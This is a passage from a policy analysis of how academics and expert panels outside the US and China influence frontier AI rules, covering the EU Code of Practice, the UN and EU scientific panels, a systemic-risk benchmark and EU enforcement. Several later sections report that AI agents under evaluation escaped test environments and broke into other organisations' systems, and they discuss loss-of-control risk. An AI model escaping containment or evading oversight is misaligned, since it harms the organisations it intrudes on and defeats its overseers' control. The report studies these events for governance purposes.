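| EU Code, chairs and vice-chairs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Singapore Consensus, committee | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

About a fifth of the report's writers came from countries without a frontier developer, or just over half if Britain is included among those countries. Britain's share is large partly because its government commissioned the series, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila. Many of the British writers work for think tanks and non-profits. Of the writers at universities and public research institutes, nine are in the United States, four in Britain and five elsewhere.

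The report makes no recommendations, so it is hard to show that a government followed it. The best record of its use comes from Canada. When the first edition appeared in January 2025, Nicolas Papernot said that Canada's new safety research programme would try to answer some of the questions it raised (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). The programme opened for applications the next day, so its plans must already have been largely complete, and the report probably didn't change what Canada funded.

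More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the report's advisory panel. The published list includes China, India, Switzerland and Singapore, but not the United States, where most frontier developers are.

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of about 100 people in April 2025. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Three members of its committee were at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two in Montreal and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Singapore's main contribution was arguably to get the Americans and the Chinese to agree on a list. But agreeing on priorities requires very little of the participants, and a funder or company changing its spending because of the list would be better evidence of influence.

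These groups also share members, so adding up their seats would overstate how many researchers have this kind of influence. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups, helped plan the Singapore Consensus, and sits on the EU's and the UN's scientific panels. Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code are now on the EU panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act.

### Two panels chosen by nationality

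The European Commission recruited 60 experts to its scientific panel, with at most three nationals from any one country. Two are American, two are British, one is Chinese, and the other 55 are from other countries. Most of the 60 work in academia.

Panel members often work outside their home countries. The Chinese member, Zhijing Jin, works in Toronto and Tübingen. Three current members are at the University of Cambridge but are listed under Ireland, Italy and Spain, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a campus in Tübingen, also announced three members: Jin, Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi.

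The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on classifying and testing models. The Commission decides whether to act on an alert.

The UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member AI panel in February 2026 for three years, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The UN's *Panel Members* lists two members under the United States, two under China and one under Britain. But eight members hold posts at American universities, including a Senegalese and a Latvian computer scientist who both teach at Princeton. At least 17 work at universities outside the United States, China and Britain, including Makerere in Uganda, KAIST in South Korea and ETH Zurich. Four members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta or Salesforce and are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The Salesforce employee is also a Stanford professor and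 is one of the eight with American university posts.

In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's argument that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped. It published the brief within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a UN body, but it has no power over OpenAI.

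Documents written by experts can also spread mistakes. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complained that the panel's earlier report, published in July, defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. Governments tend to copy definitions from one another, so a poorly worded definition could end up in laws that the panel's members never see.

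### One requirement in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives the details. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, Bengio, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the three working groups on safety.

One of the Code's requirements, testing by independent outsiders, clearly draws on earlier research. Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that developers give trusted researchers deeper access to models, and other academics made similar arguments about audits. The first draft, in November 2024, asked for independent expert assessment where appropriate. The third draft, in March 2025, committed companies to an outside assessment before release, with some exceptions.

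The final text keeps the commitment but has two large exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. Schwab and colleagues conclude that even the EU does not require third-party involvement.

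This requirement is difficult to credit to any one paper because the Code has no academic reference list and nearly a thousand participants, including the companies, commented on the drafts. But academics wrote those drafts, so this is a documented case of university experts shaping a rule, though it is unclear which research persuaded them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

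A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can choose another way to show compliance. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU has since dropped the Commission's power to give such a code general validity, so the most detailed developer rules in their sample bind only the companies that accepted them.

### Are there tests for the Code's risks?

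The Code prioritises four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company needs suitable tests to produce good evidence about these risks, and the best-known benchmarks are a poor source of such tests.

Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. Most of the relevant questions dealt with familiar faults such as inventing facts. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, the abilities most closely tied to loss of control. The study covered general benchmarks, so it does not show how much of the gap specialised safety tests could fill.

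Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of this gap in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Jin is the senior author, and the team has members in Toronto, Zurich and Tübingen as well as at American universities. They assigned each of 19 public benchmarks to one of the Code's four risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items from those benchmarks.

The researchers first put each question to a model in its original form, but they leave these answers out of the final score because a model may have memorised a public test. They then reworded the question in four ways meant to keep the harm the same. Finally, they placed it in a simulated job, with invented documents and pressure to finish a task.

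The dashboard can show the average result or the worst. In the worst-case view, a model that refuses four versions of a harmful request but complies with the fifth gets the score for the fifth. Switching to this view lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop may come from the rewriting itself, since a human checker found that only 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm.

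Users can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the model's capability on Artificial Analysis's index and *w* the chosen weight, the combined score is *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets 80 when *w* is 0, about 57 when *w* is 0.5, and 40 when *w* is 1. A very capable model can therefore rank below a weaker one that behaves worse. That is defensible, because a capable model can do more damage when it fails, but it makes the ranking depend on a value judgement.

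Anthropic had the highest overall score in the published snapshot, at 73.5, and Mistral, the EU's leading developer, had the lowest, at 17.9. No company reached 60 on harmful manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues don't present the scores as a measure of legal compliance, but their survey suggests that readers could miss this. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

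The index shows how a university group can turn a vague legal category into something people can test and argue about. Jin can tell regulators about it directly through her seat on the EU panel, but there is no public record of the AI Office using the index.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Outside the EU, few governments have rules that would give such tests legal effect. By 30 July 2026, the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied had 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills. Sixteen of the twenty covered at least three of the study's four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

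Evaluation, the subject closest to universities' work, is an extreme case. Of 136 provisions on it, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. These two are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. The Korean one is doubtful, because the study's summary lists only the EU as having a binding duty of this kind.

Most of the provisions let organisations check themselves. Ninety mention self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party. Only two call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. The instruments rarely set thresholds for passing. A university could supply them, but in most of these countries nobody would have to meet them.

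Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted stricter bills, but none had passed by the end of July. The Chilean experts the team consulted expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

The figures describe legal texts, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the team that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. The study's categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so well.

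### Can these countries influence developers?

People who think middle powers can influence frontier developers usually point first to market access. A company that wants European customers has to meet European conditions. If a condition concerns the model itself, such as how well it resists requests for help with a weapon, building a separate European version may cost more than applying the same safeguard everywhere. Iradukunda made this argument about the Code in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues.

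Expertise is the other source of influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that states placed between the United States and China can use the opacity of AI systems to gain influence over how governments manage AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that middle powers strengthen their existing network for sharing information about AI risks, since public alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had made governments and companies more willing to cooperate.

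The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this whole approach is a mistake. He concedes that the Code's safety chapter is a very effective tool for carrying out the AI Act. But he worries that when a rule becomes burdensome, a frontier developer could ask the American government for help, and European governments that fear retaliation would probably back down.

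Leicht also argues that foreign regulation works best when few politicians are paying attention, because mid-level officials can then agree on technical rules and companies can get used to them before anyone objects. He writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over" because AI is now far too prominent for this to work.

Leicht adds that the attempt has drawbacks, since American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and advocates in middle powers lose credibility at home if they seem to put a global mission ahead of the national interest. He would prefer these advocates to work on defences against misuse and on what their countries will do if AI moves income from local workers to American companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their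 own governments and economies.

The market argument has a weakness that doesn't depend on American politics. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's (2026) counter-argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full safety paperwork. Privacy law was different because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored people's data. Christoph's argument seems to hold for rules about documents but not for rules that force a change in the model. The Code contains both kinds, so its influence outside Europe probably varies by measure.

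The EU can threaten a developer with the loss of a large market. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore have strong laboratories but lack that power, so their researchers often have more influence through institutions outside their own countries. For example, Bengio, a Canadian professor, helped write the Code, which sets European rules for American companies, while Canada has no comparable law.

Leicht published his critique in January 2026, before the EU could enforce these rules. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. A regulation on procedure followed on 10 August. It covers how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This gives academics a formal way to take part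 in an investigation.

So far the Commission has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed over the summer that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

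The EU's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told members at the meeting that the first requests had already gone out, so the meeting can't have prompted those requests, although the panel may have given advice earlier.

By 6 December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not opened formal proceedings or fined either company, but it was preparing to investigate both and could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

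The lack of fines is weak evidence for Leicht, because four months is a short time for a regulator. The companies' replies are little evidence against him either, since answering questions takes little effort and his prediction concerns demands that hurt them. The American government's brief attempt to hold up British testing of new models is better evidence for his view, because it shows that the government is willing to interfere with foreign oversight.

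The law may be a bigger obstacle than American pressure. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape at that stage. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act goes that far.

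Even a successful investigation might not settle the dispute. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face incident, before the Commission sent its requests. If the company tightens them again next year, the Commission will get credit only if a document links the change to its demands.
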